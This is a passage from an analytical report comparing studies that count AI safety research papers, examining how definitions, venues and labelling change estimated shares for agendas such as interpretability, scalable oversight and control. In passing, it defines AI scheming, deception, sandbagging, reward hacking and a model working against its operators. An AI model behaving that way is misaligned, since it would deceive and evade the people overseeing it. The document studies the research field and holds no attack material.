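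The mix of countries also affects the worldwide share. China and India together account for about 35% of AI articles but only about 16% of safety articles. If either country's AI research grew faster than the rest of the world's, the worldwide share could fall even if each country's own share stayed the same.

### The same conferences counted twice

The ten conferences include the tracker's three, so the two frontier counts can be compared fairly closely. For ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together, Silva and Oduro count the same number of accepted papers as the tracker in 2020, 2022 and 2023. The counts differ by one paper in 2024 and 70 in 2025. The only large difference is in 2021, when the tracker has 298 more.

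Silva and Oduro give yearly safety totals for all ten conferences together, so the next table sets the tracker's three conferences against those ten.

| Year | Tracker: safety papers | Tracker: share | Ten conferences: safety papers | Ten conferences: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–2022 | 79 | 0.8% | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
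| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The shares are never more than about 0.3 percentage points apart. For 2020 to 2025 as a whole, the tracker's share is 3.2% and Silva and Oduro's is 3.1%. The tracker's headline figure of 4.2% is higher almost entirely because it includes 2026.

If the two studies agreed exactly on the three conferences they share, the other seven would have had a safety share of 0.2% in 2020, 1.4% in 2023 and 6.9% in 2025. This rise is plausible because three of the seven are language-processing conferences, where safety work on chatbots would appear once chatbots were common.

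But the close match may be partly luck. Silva and Oduro's centrality gate lowered their safety share from 4.6% to 3.1%. The tracker has no such gate, but if it had applied its definition as loosely as their screen did, its share would have been well above 3.2%. The gate lowered the share by 1.5 percentage points, while the two studies' final figures differ by only 0.1. Someone who compared one study's screened papers with the other's confirmed papers could easily conclude that the studies disagreed.

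Matching totals also don't prove that the two studies counted the same papers, and the studies' largest topics differed in the early years. Comparing the individual papers would show how far the two sets overlap, and Silva and Oduro plan to release their labels when their paper is accepted for publication.

### Two sets of labels on the same papers

Silva and Oduro compared their screen's classifications of individual papers with Roytburg and Miller's labels. Of Roytburg and Miller's papers, 5,446 came from conferences in the ten-conference corpus, and Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 of these (79%) by title, conference and year. Each row below shows how Silva and Oduro's screen classified the matched papers with a given Roytburg and Miller label.

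| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

Roytburg and Miller's broader definition of safety includes explainability, so it covers 2,226 of the matched papers, more than three times the roughly 680 that Silva and Oduro's screen classified as safety. Those 680 include nearly 100 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called ethics.

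The percentages come from the screen, before the centrality gate removed any papers. The gap between the final counts would be wider still.

The definition explains much of the gap, because Roytburg and Miller include robustness, uncertainty and verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a requirement). It explains another part less convincingly. Silva and Oduro put almost a third of the "safety" papers in general machine learning, often because the papers used safety vocabulary in another sense. Even a reader who prefers a broad definition of AI safety might not want to count those.

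The comparison leaves out papers that Roytburg and Miller didn't select, and there seem to be many. Silva and Oduro's screen found roughly 1,600 safety papers from 2020 to 2024. Roytburg and Miller's selection contains about 680 of the screen's safety papers that could be matched, and perhaps 180 more that couldn't. Even if all of these were from before 2025, the selection would be missing about half of the 1,600.

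Some of the missing papers are probably doubtful cases that the gate later removed. Others may not have matched the keywords. The printed keywords include "value misalignment" and "AI alignment research" but not "alignment" on its own, so the search could miss an abstract about aligning a language model.

The 2.8% and 3.1% in the first table therefore describe largely different papers, even though the percentages are close. Roytburg and Miller's broader definition raises their percentage, but their search misses more papers, and the two effects happen to cancel.

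### Adding or dropping a conference

Roytburg and Miller's counts by conference show how the mix of venues affects the combined share of safety and ethics papers:

| Conferences included | All papers | Safety and ethics papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 102,329 | 6,442 | 6.3% |
| Four on machine learning | 48,122 | 2,825 | 5.9% |
| Five on language processing | 52,604 | 2,156 | 4.1% |
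| Three on ethics or safety | 1,603 | 1,461 | 91% |

The three specialised conferences published less than 2% of all the papers but nearly a quarter of those on safety or ethics. Without them, the share of papers on safety or ethics would fall from 6.3% to 4.9%.

Including ethics conferences affects the share of frontier safety papers much less than the share of ethics papers. Only 63 of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers appeared at their three ethics conferences. Without those conferences, the safety share would stay at 3.1%, while the ethics share for 2025 would fall from 6.0% to 4.2%.

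The choice of venues affects the claim that safety overtook ethics in 2025. Across all ten conferences, safety led by 1,282 papers to 1,213. AIES published 238 papers that year, so including one more ethics conference of that size could have put ethics ahead. At the seven machine learning and language conferences, safety led by 1,255 to 836. Under Silva and Oduro's definitions, the claim is therefore fairly secure for mainstream conferences, but for research in general it depends on which venues are included. The comparison wouldn't make sense under a definition like ETO's, which counts most research on bias as safety.

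Which parts of a conference a study includes can also matter. Silva and Oduro use only main-track papers and leave out workshops, demonstrations, student papers, the tracks for datasets and benchmarks, and "Findings", a companion publication for papers that language conferences accept outside the main programme. Roytburg and Miller include Findings and any workshop papers, demonstrations and tutorials in the proceedings. This gives them 52,604 language-processing papers, compared with Silva and Oduro's 14,605, so Roytburg and Miller's overall share depends much more on what language researchers publish.

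Excluding dataset and benchmark tracks probably lowers the number of safety papers counted, because new tests for dangerous behaviour would suit those tracks. It is unclear how much this lowers the share of safety papers, since those tracks also contain many benchmarks unrelated to safety.

### What each corpus leaves out

Conference studies miss papers that researchers post online as preprints but never publish at one of the chosen conferences. Roytburg and Miller left preprints out because they are not peer-reviewed, many would be counted twice when a conference later accepted them, and finding the relevant ones by following links between papers would have distorted a study of who works with whom. CSET's counts include preprints as well as journal articles, conference papers and working papers, according to Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026).

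Preprints can outnumber the safety papers found at conferences. *A genealogy of AI safety* estimates that arXiv papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. That is more than all the safety papers Silva and Oduro found at ten conferences in 2025. According to the essay, the number rose because the method had stopped being a safety topic and become standard practice. A study that included preprints and counted every use of the method as safety could report more than twice as many safety papers as one that did neither.

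*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* acknowledges that a large part of AI safety research appears in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts. It recommends reading its figures as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, not of the whole field. The conference figures also cover only accepted papers, so the safety share could rise if reviewers became more willing to accept safety papers, even if the share submitted did not increase.

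A search through citations can find some of this work, but it also misses papers. The collection described in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* has grown to nearly 4,000 papers, almost twice Silva and Oduro's total. When a reader suggested two more sources, its author found that the collection had nothing from Distill, an online journal known for interpretability research, and lacked two papers from Transformer Circuits, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish. The author also expects to have missed papers from 2020 and 2021 in particular, which would exaggerate growth.

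**Research in Chinese.** ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese, though it may still include Chinese articles that have an English title and abstract. Adding the missing articles would raise the number of safety papers but could lower their share. For example, suppose ETO added 500,000 Chinese-language AI articles and 1.5% of them were about safety, the same share as among its existing articles with Chinese authors. The number of safety articles would rise by 7,500, and their worldwide share would fall from about 3.1% to 2.7%.

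Roytburg and Miller's data run to 2025 but lack that year's ICML and NeurIPS papers, because the proceedings weren't yet in the databases they used. Silva and Oduro count 8,616 accepted papers at those two conferences. At the tracker's 2025 safety share of 6.1%, about 520 of them would be frontier-safety papers, which is a large omission in a field of a few thousand papers. Silva and Oduro left out 2026 altogether for a similar reason.

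A list built from the publications of known safety organisations would miss most of the recent growth. The tracker searched the full text of each safety paper for links to such organisations, training programmes and funders. It found them in 5 of 9 papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that it could retrieve. Papers with a known link therefore grew 30-fold, while safety papers as a whole grew more than 100-fold. The tracker missed an estimated 10% or so of affiliations, too few to explain the difference.

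### Which findings hold under every choice

The share of AI research that is about safety has risen under every definition and in every corpus with figures for more than one year. In all nine countries that appear in ETO's lists for both safety and AI in general, safety articles grew faster than AI articles between 2019 and 2024. In the United States, safety articles grew by 66% and AI articles by 35%. In China, they grew by 365% and 119%.

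The sharp rise after 2023 is also well supported, though by fewer independent sources. From 2023 to 2024, the number of safety papers rose 3.7-fold in the tracker and 3.6-fold in Silva and Oduro's study, while accepted papers grew by about 35% in both. The two studies used related models and similar definitions, so they could share some errors. But even without the centrality gate, the share of safety papers in Silva and Oduro's study would still have risen from roughly 3% to 5.5% in that year. ETO, which used a different method and definition, reports an especially large jump in 2023. The jump may have come earlier there because ETO's corpus includes preprints, which often appear months before the conference version.

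Growth estimates vary much more. ETO reports that safety research grew by 312%, or about fourfold, between 2018 and 2023. The tracker shows an 11-fold increase between 2019 and 2023.

Silva and Oduro's data show that the definition alone could produce such a gap. At the same conferences and with the same labels, the share of frontier-safety papers rose 13-fold between 2020 and 2025, while the share of safety and ethics papers together rose about 2.4-fold, from 5.1% to 12.4%. Research on fairness and privacy was already well established in 2020, so a definition that includes it starts from a much higher base.

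A low base also makes growth figures sensitive to small changes. The tracker's 25-fold rise in share starts from nine papers in 2019. If the model missed another nine relevant papers that year, the actual rise was about 12-fold. Starting from 2020 instead has nearly the same effect.

The estimated share of safety research is the least stable result. For periods ending in 2024, estimates range from 1.8% to more than 4%, depending on the definition and the denominator. The share for the latest single year is several times higher than the average for the preceding years. Safety is still a minority subject in every general corpus. At Silva and Oduro's ten conferences in 2025, seven out of eight papers were classified as neither safety nor ethics.

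## How do boundary choices change the estimates for interpretability, scalable oversight and other agendas?

An agenda is a line of research within AI safety, such as interpretability. Its estimated share of the field depends on which papers a study counts as AI safety and how the study separates that agenda from related ones. Two studies can therefore report the same size for the field but very different figures for an agenda.

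Four agendas need a definition before the counts:

- **Interpretability** tries to work out how a model represents information and reaches its answers by examining what happens inside it.
- **Scalable oversight** looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check, for instance by having other AI systems help the supervisor.
- **Alignment training** trains a model to behave as people want, for example by rewarding the answers they prefer.
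- **Control** tries to stop a model from doing serious damage even if it is deliberately working against its operators, for example by having a weaker but more trusted model check its actions.

### Counts from the two 2026 studies

The three-conference tracker, described in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, divides its 2,328 safety papers among 17 topics. Silva and Oduro divide their 2,182 among 19.

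| Agenda | Tracker: papers | Tracker: share | Silva and Oduro: papers | Silva and Oduro: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% | 761 | 34.9% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% | 127 | 5.8% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% | 422 | 19.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% | 113 | 5.2% |
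| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% | 11 | 0.5% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% | 18 | 0.8% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% | 14 | 0.6% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% | 37 | 1.7% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% | 2 | 0.1% |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | No such topic | – | 91 | 4.2% |
| All other topics | 89 | 3.8% | 64 | 2.9% |
| **Total** | **2,328** | **100%** | **2,182** | **100%** |

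Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could do serious harm, for example by helping someone make a weapon. A model is scheming when it secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason and choose.

In both studies, interpretability is the largest agenda and alignment training makes up just under a fifth of safety papers. The results differ more for the small agendas. Silva and Oduro found 28 papers on control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk, and concluded that the catastrophic risks used to make the public case for the field are "almost absent from its peer-reviewed output". The tracker has 101 papers on the same four topics. They are still rare, at 4.3% of its total, but that is more than three times their 1.3% share in Silva and Oduro's study.

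### Why the two studies differ

About 43% of the tracker's safety papers are from 2026, a year that Silva and Oduro don't cover, so fast-growing topics should have a higher share in the tracker than in their data. This probably explains part of the difference for scheming, monitoring and dangerous-capability evaluations, all of which the tracker describes as starting from essentially zero.

The extra year could also lower the tracker's share for interpretability, which has been falling as a share of safety papers, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If the tracker's share up to 2025 was the same as Silva and Oduro's, 34.9%, interpretability would account for about 464 of its 1,329 papers from those years, leaving 193 of the 999 papers from 2026, or 19%. That seems too steep a drop for one year, since interpretability and monitoring together still made up 33% of safety papers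 at Silva and Oduro's ten conferences in 2025. Their seven additional conferences may publish a different mix of safety research.

Adversarial robustness and red-teaming overlap in meaning. The tracker gives adversarial robustness more than twice the share of papers that Silva and Oduro's study does, and red-teaming a much smaller share. Together, the two topics make up 25.1% of the tracker's papers and 25.2% of Silva and Oduro's. The two studies may therefore give similar estimates of how much research there is on attacking and defending models, and differ mainly in how they label it.

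A paper on a new jailbreak could be classified as red-teaming, because it tests a model by attacking it, or as robustness, because it shows that unusual inputs can defeat the model's training. A commenter on *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* suggested splitting adversarial robustness into several kinds of jailbreak, including those found by red-teaming models. That would make at least some red-teaming a part of robustness.

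Older research on image classifiers can't explain the whole difference. The tracker has only 105 safety papers from 2020–2022 and nine from 2019, so at least 184 of its 298 papers on adversarial robustness came out in 2023 or later. Some of these 184 may still be about image classifiers, and Silva and Oduro's rules would exclude them. The near-perfect match between the combined shares may therefore be partly luck.

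The tracker lacks two of Silva and Oduro's topics, evaluations of harm and trustworthiness (91 papers) and third-party auditing (13 papers). Its model might therefore have classified papers that test chatbots for harmful answers as dangerous-capability evaluations, which could help explain why the tracker found 55 such evaluations and Silva and Oduro only 11. Silva and Oduro's three evaluation topics together contain 115 papers, or 5.3%, so on this wider definition they found more evaluation research than the tracker did.

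The exact topic definitions would help to test these explanations, but Silva and Oduro haven't released theirs. The appendix they cite for the definitions instead reports how often harm to people comes up in each topic.

One topic group is named "Capability Control & Unlearning", but its only topic is alignment training. Papers on removing dangerous knowledge from a model may therefore share a topic with papers on training a chatbot to be polite.

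Only Silva and Oduro applied a centrality gate, which removed papers that treated safety as a side note. The gate may have removed a larger proportion of papers on some topics than on others, which would change the topics' shares. For instance, papers on reward models may be more likely than papers on scheming to aim at better performance, and so more likely to fail the gate.

The gate could account for all of the difference in scalable oversight's share. Suppose scalable oversight made up 7.0% of the 3,172 safety papers that reached the gate, the same share as in the tracker. That would be about 223 papers, of which 113, or 51%, passed, compared with 69% of safety papers in general. This lower pass rate would produce Silva and Oduro's 5.2% share even if they and the tracker defined scalable oversight the same way. Silva and Oduro don't publish pass rates by topic, so this explanation is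 unconfirmed.

Silva and Oduro's two language models agreed on a paper's topic group 85% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, which is good agreement with so many groups to choose from. But one group combines adversarial robustness with red-teaming, and another combines control, safeguards, scheming and dangerous-capability evaluations, so these figures don't measure how well the models separate the topics within either group.

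Even when the models agree on most papers, the estimate for a small agenda can be uncertain. The 85% agreement rate covers both ethics and safety papers. If it held for safety papers alone, the models would put roughly 330 of them in different groups, while Silva and Oduro's whole group for scalable oversight and value learning has only 132 papers.

### One label per paper

Both studies count each paper under one topic. Silva and Oduro's model could also assign a second topic, but their published counts use only the primary one.

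Suppose a paper describes a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activity to detect when the model is lying. Its method is interpretability, its practical use is monitoring, and its subject is deception. If each paper gets one label, this one counts toward only one of the three agendas.

Assigning each paper to only one topic makes the topic counts add up to the total, but it can greatly understate small agendas that overlap with large ones. If 5% of the tracker's interpretability papers were also about monitoring, counting those 33 papers under both topics would raise monitoring from 53 papers to 86, an increase of 62%. If a fifth of the monitoring papers were also about interpretability, counting them under both topics would add only 11 papers to interpretability, an increase of less than 2%.

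Control may be affected even more because its methods have their own topics. These methods include monitoring a model's actions, restricting what it can do, and attacking those restrictions to test them. The tracker puts 252 papers under monitoring and safeguards. If a tenth of these were also about control, the count for control would rise from 9 to about 34.

Allowing several labels per paper avoids this problem. *The Guardrail*, a website that uses a language model to sort new safety papers from arXiv, has ten broad areas, including AI control, and 52 finer tags. With several labels per paper, the agendas' shares no longer add up to 100%, and a model that assigns tags loosely will make every agenda look bigger. A study could report both the number of papers mainly about an agenda and the number that deal with it at all.

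### Two boundary changes

Excluding adversarial robustness from AI safety would raise the shares of interpretability and scalable oversight without any new papers. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* drew a similar boundary, leaving out most work on adversarial examples. Removing the tracker's 298 robustness papers would reduce its total to 2,030, raising interpretability from 28% to 32% of safety papers and scalable oversight from 7% to 8%.

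Removing a topic with share *r* multiplies the share of every remaining topic by the same amount:

new share = old share ÷ (1 − r)

For the tracker, *r* is 0.128, so every other agenda's share grows by about 15% of its old value. Excluding Silva and Oduro's smaller robustness category would raise the other shares by only 6%.

Removing adversarial robustness would probably also make AI safety as a whole appear to have grown faster. It was the tracker's largest topic from 2020 to 2022, so the early totals would probably fall by a larger proportion than the recent ones.

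The other boundary change is to count explainability for narrow models as interpretability. An example is a method that shows which parts of an X-ray led a program to diagnose pneumonia. The tracker puts such papers in its reliability and explainability class, but its write-up gives no total for that class, so it doesn't show how many papers would move to interpretability.

Silva and Oduro's comparison with Roytburg and Miller's labels gives a rough estimate of how much the boundary affects interpretability. Of the 344 matched papers that Roytburg and Miller labeled explainability, Silva and Oduro's screen put 44.5%, or about 153, in the reliability class. Moving those 153 papers into interpretability would raise its count from 761 to 914. The total would also grow, so interpretability's share would rise from 34.9% to 39.1%.

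The real increase would probably be larger, because Roytburg and Miller's selection is incomplete. The last row of the table shows what would happen if their selection contained only half of the papers that should move.

| Boundary | Safety papers | Interpretability | Scalable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker, as published | 2,328 | 657 (28.2%) | 164 (7.0%) |
| Tracker, without adversarial robustness | 2,030 | 657 (32.4%) | 164 (8.1%) |
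| Silva and Oduro, as published | 2,182 | 761 (34.9%) | 113 (5.2%) |
| Silva and Oduro, without adversarial robustness | 2,055 | 761 (37.0%) | 113 (5.5%) |
| Silva and Oduro, with 153 explainability papers | 2,335 | 914 (39.1%) | 113 (4.8%) |
| Silva and Oduro, with 306 explainability papers | 2,488 | 1,067 (42.9%) | 113 (4.5%) |

Interpretability's share of safety papers ranges from 28% to 43% in this table, but it is the largest agenda in every row. Scalable oversight's share ranges from 4.5% to 8.1%, even though none of the changes affects which papers belong to it.

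A stricter definition could also lower the estimate for interpretability. Using their model, Silva and Oduro found that 37% of safety abstracts, or about 800, didn't describe any harm in the language of either safety or ethics. A definition that required authors to name a harm would exclude all of these. Interpretability would probably lose the most papers, because researchers can explain how a model stores facts without mentioning anything that might go wrong.

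### Why scalable oversight is hard to count

Many scalable oversight methods are also ordinary ways to train a chatbot. A reward model, for example, learns to predict which answers people prefer, then scores a chatbot's answers during training. A paper on more accurate reward models might be about supervising answers that people can't judge (scalable oversight), teaching a chatbot to follow instructions (alignment training), or getting better results in mathematics (general capabilities), and its abstract could mention all three.

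Papers on debate are hard to classify because the term covers two kinds of research. In the safety version, two AI systems argue for different answers so that a person can judge a question that would otherwise be too difficult. Researchers also have several models argue with one another simply to get more accurate answers. A study based only on abstracts may separate the two by whether the researchers mention human supervision.

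People who compile lists of safety research also classify the same method differently. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and AI feedback replaces some human feedback. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt* (2025) lists it under value learning, next to reinforcement learning from human feedback, and has a separate category for scalable oversight. The reading list *AI Safety Papers* (not the website of the same name for Riedel and Deibel's database) groups it with papers on debate and on weak models that supervise stronger ones.

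Some lists put scalable oversight papers under categories with other names. Delaney and colleagues filed a paper on prover-verifier games, in which one model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check, under "enhancing human feedback". They acknowledged that the best category can be unclear when a paper covers several areas. The *Black-box safety* page of an online review of safety research lists 16 papers on changing a model after its initial training and 12 on using existing models to improve and align others. Research on AI feedback could reasonably go in either group.

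Scalable oversight is also small compared with the categories around it, so a minor change in their boundaries has a large effect. Moving a tenth of the tracker's alignment training papers into scalable oversight would raise it from 164 papers to 210, an increase of 28%. The agenda would roughly double if another study also included 0.3% of the 53,466 papers that the tracker didn't count as safety, because they were about reward models, feedback or debate.

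Including preprints widens the possible range further. *A genealogy of AI safety* estimated that arXiv had 1,777 papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2025 alone. Classifying only 5% of these as scalable oversight would add 89 papers to a study's count, not far below the 113 scalable oversight papers that Silva and Oduro found at ten conferences over six years.

### The same agendas in older counts

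Juric and colleagues found that interpretability, together with explainability, was the most important source of growth in AI safety up to 2019. Interpretability is also the largest agenda in the 2026 studies, but the two findings are mostly about different research. Juric and colleagues attributed the growth mainly to near-term applications, such as transport and medicine. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, many of the papers behind that growth would belong to reliability or ethics.

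In the 2020 study, the topic closest to scalable oversight and alignment training was value alignment. It had relatively few papers but was growing strongly, and Juric and colleagues considered it the most important subject in the long term.

The eight citation clusters that Toner and Acharya selected for CSET in 2022 covered three areas. The last two columns use their estimates of how many papers were relevant.

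| Area | Papers in clusters | Share | Estimated relevant papers | Share of relevant papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 | 40% | About 5,600 | 44–46% |
| Interpretability | 5,004 | 33% | About 4,200 | 33–34% |
| Reward learning | 4,039 | 27% | About 2,500–2,900 | 21–23% |

Robustness ranked first in Toner and Acharya's study, whereas interpretability ranks first in both 2026 studies. Different definitions alone could explain this change, because Toner and Acharya's largest cluster was almost entirely about adversarial examples, and Silva and Oduro leave out most attacks on image classifiers. The tracker is better evidence that the field itself changed, because it applied the same categories to every year and found that interpretability overtook adversarial robustness in 2023.

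Toner and Acharya thought robustness was the clearest category and interpretability was far more of a judgement call. For example, they left out a cluster on "disentanglement", which trains models to represent real-world concepts separately. This makes a model easier to interpret, but researchers often do it for other reasons. They also left out a cluster on language processing that included work on how models represent language. Including both clusters in full would have added 887 papers, increasing the interpretability total by 18%.

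Reward learning had the least certain boundary. Toner and Acharya included papers on robots that learn by imitating people. They called this a borderline decision because much of the work didn't seem to help with specifying better goals. Most papers in their largest reward learning cluster were about this kind of imitation. Without that cluster, the number of reward learning papers would have fallen from 4,039 to 1,787, and their share of the total from 27% to 14%.

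CSET also found that much of the research in these clusters had other aims, such as making robots respond better to individual users. Its 27% for reward learning was mostly about robots, while the 5–7% for scalable oversight in 2026 comes from conferences where most of the relevant work is about language models, so the lower figures are not evidence that the agenda collapsed.

### Does a low count mean that an agenda is neglected?

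The tracker found nine papers on control and Silva and Oduro found two. These numbers could reflect a real shortage of research, but they also depend on where researchers publish and how the studies label the papers:

papers counted = papers that exist × share published in the corpus × share given the label

Suppose researchers wrote 60 papers on control between 2020 and 2025, and eight of them appeared in the main programme of the ten conferences. If the model labelled two of those eight as control and the other six as monitoring or safeguards, the study would report two control papers, one-thirtieth of the total.

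The comparison with other agendas would be misleading too. Silva and Oduro counted 380 times as many papers on interpretability as on control. If half of all interpretability papers appeared at these conferences and the model recognised 90% of those, there would be about 1,700 in total, or 28 times as many as the 60 on control. That is still a large gap, so a low count can correctly show that an agenda is small but greatly exaggerate how small it is.

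Some evidence suggests that publication habits affect the counts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019), one ICLR workshop accepted 35 safety papers, five of them on long-term safety or value alignment. The tracker counts only nine safety papers in the main programmes of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS for 2019. The workshop used a broader definition, but its five long-term papers alone equal more than half of the tracker's total.

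Something similar may be true of research on deception. Arb Research's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 13 papers on evaluations of deception, 7 on scheming and 9 on sandbagging. The total of 29 is about twice the 14 papers that Silva and Oduro found in six years, though some papers may appear on more than one list and Arb Research also includes blog posts. Arb Research says it mostly finds research on problems that are already clear enough to write a paper about, so even its list probably misses early work.

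Juric and colleagues noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had decided not to publish most of its work for security reasons. They suggested that decisions like this might partly explain the low counts for reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in an unintended way, and for interruptibility, or whether people can safely stop a system.

Different evidence would support each explanation for the low count of control papers:

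| Explanation | How to test it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers publish elsewhere | Compile a list of control papers from preprints, workshops, forums and company reports, then look up where each appeared | Many papers, few of them in the conferences' main programmes |
| Studies use other labels | Have people read a sample of conference papers on monitoring, safeguards, red-teaming and scheming, without seeing the original labels | Many that they would also call control |
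| Conferences reject the papers | Compare rejected and accepted submissions at ICLR, which publishes both | A much lower acceptance rate for control than for other topics |
| Researchers write few papers | Combine the results above with a count of people and money devoted to control | Few papers anywhere, and few people working on them |

The labels would be the quickest to check. One person could use the tracker's published reasoning to review its 252 papers on monitoring and safeguards in a few days. Silva and Oduro could also report how often their model gave control as a paper's second topic. Testing the first explanation would take longer, but The Guardrail's tag for AI control provides a starting list that doesn't depend on conference acceptance.

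A falling share is even weaker evidence of neglect than a low count. Agent foundations went from about six papers in 2020 to about eight in 2025, but Silva and Oduro say it "almost disappeared" because its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Its share fell because the total number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282. The share for interpretability and monitoring also fell, from 56% to 33%, while the number of papers grew 22-fold, from 19 to roughly 417.

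A high paper count doesn't show that an agenda has enough research. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* reports one person's impression that most of the nearly 4,000 papers in its collection aren't substantive, because academics have reasons to publish that have little to do with preventing catastrophes. It also warns against relying on Claude's scores for how novel or applicable each paper is. But if the impression is even partly right, a funder would learn more from asking specialists which problems in an agenda remain unsolved than from comparing paper counts across agendas.
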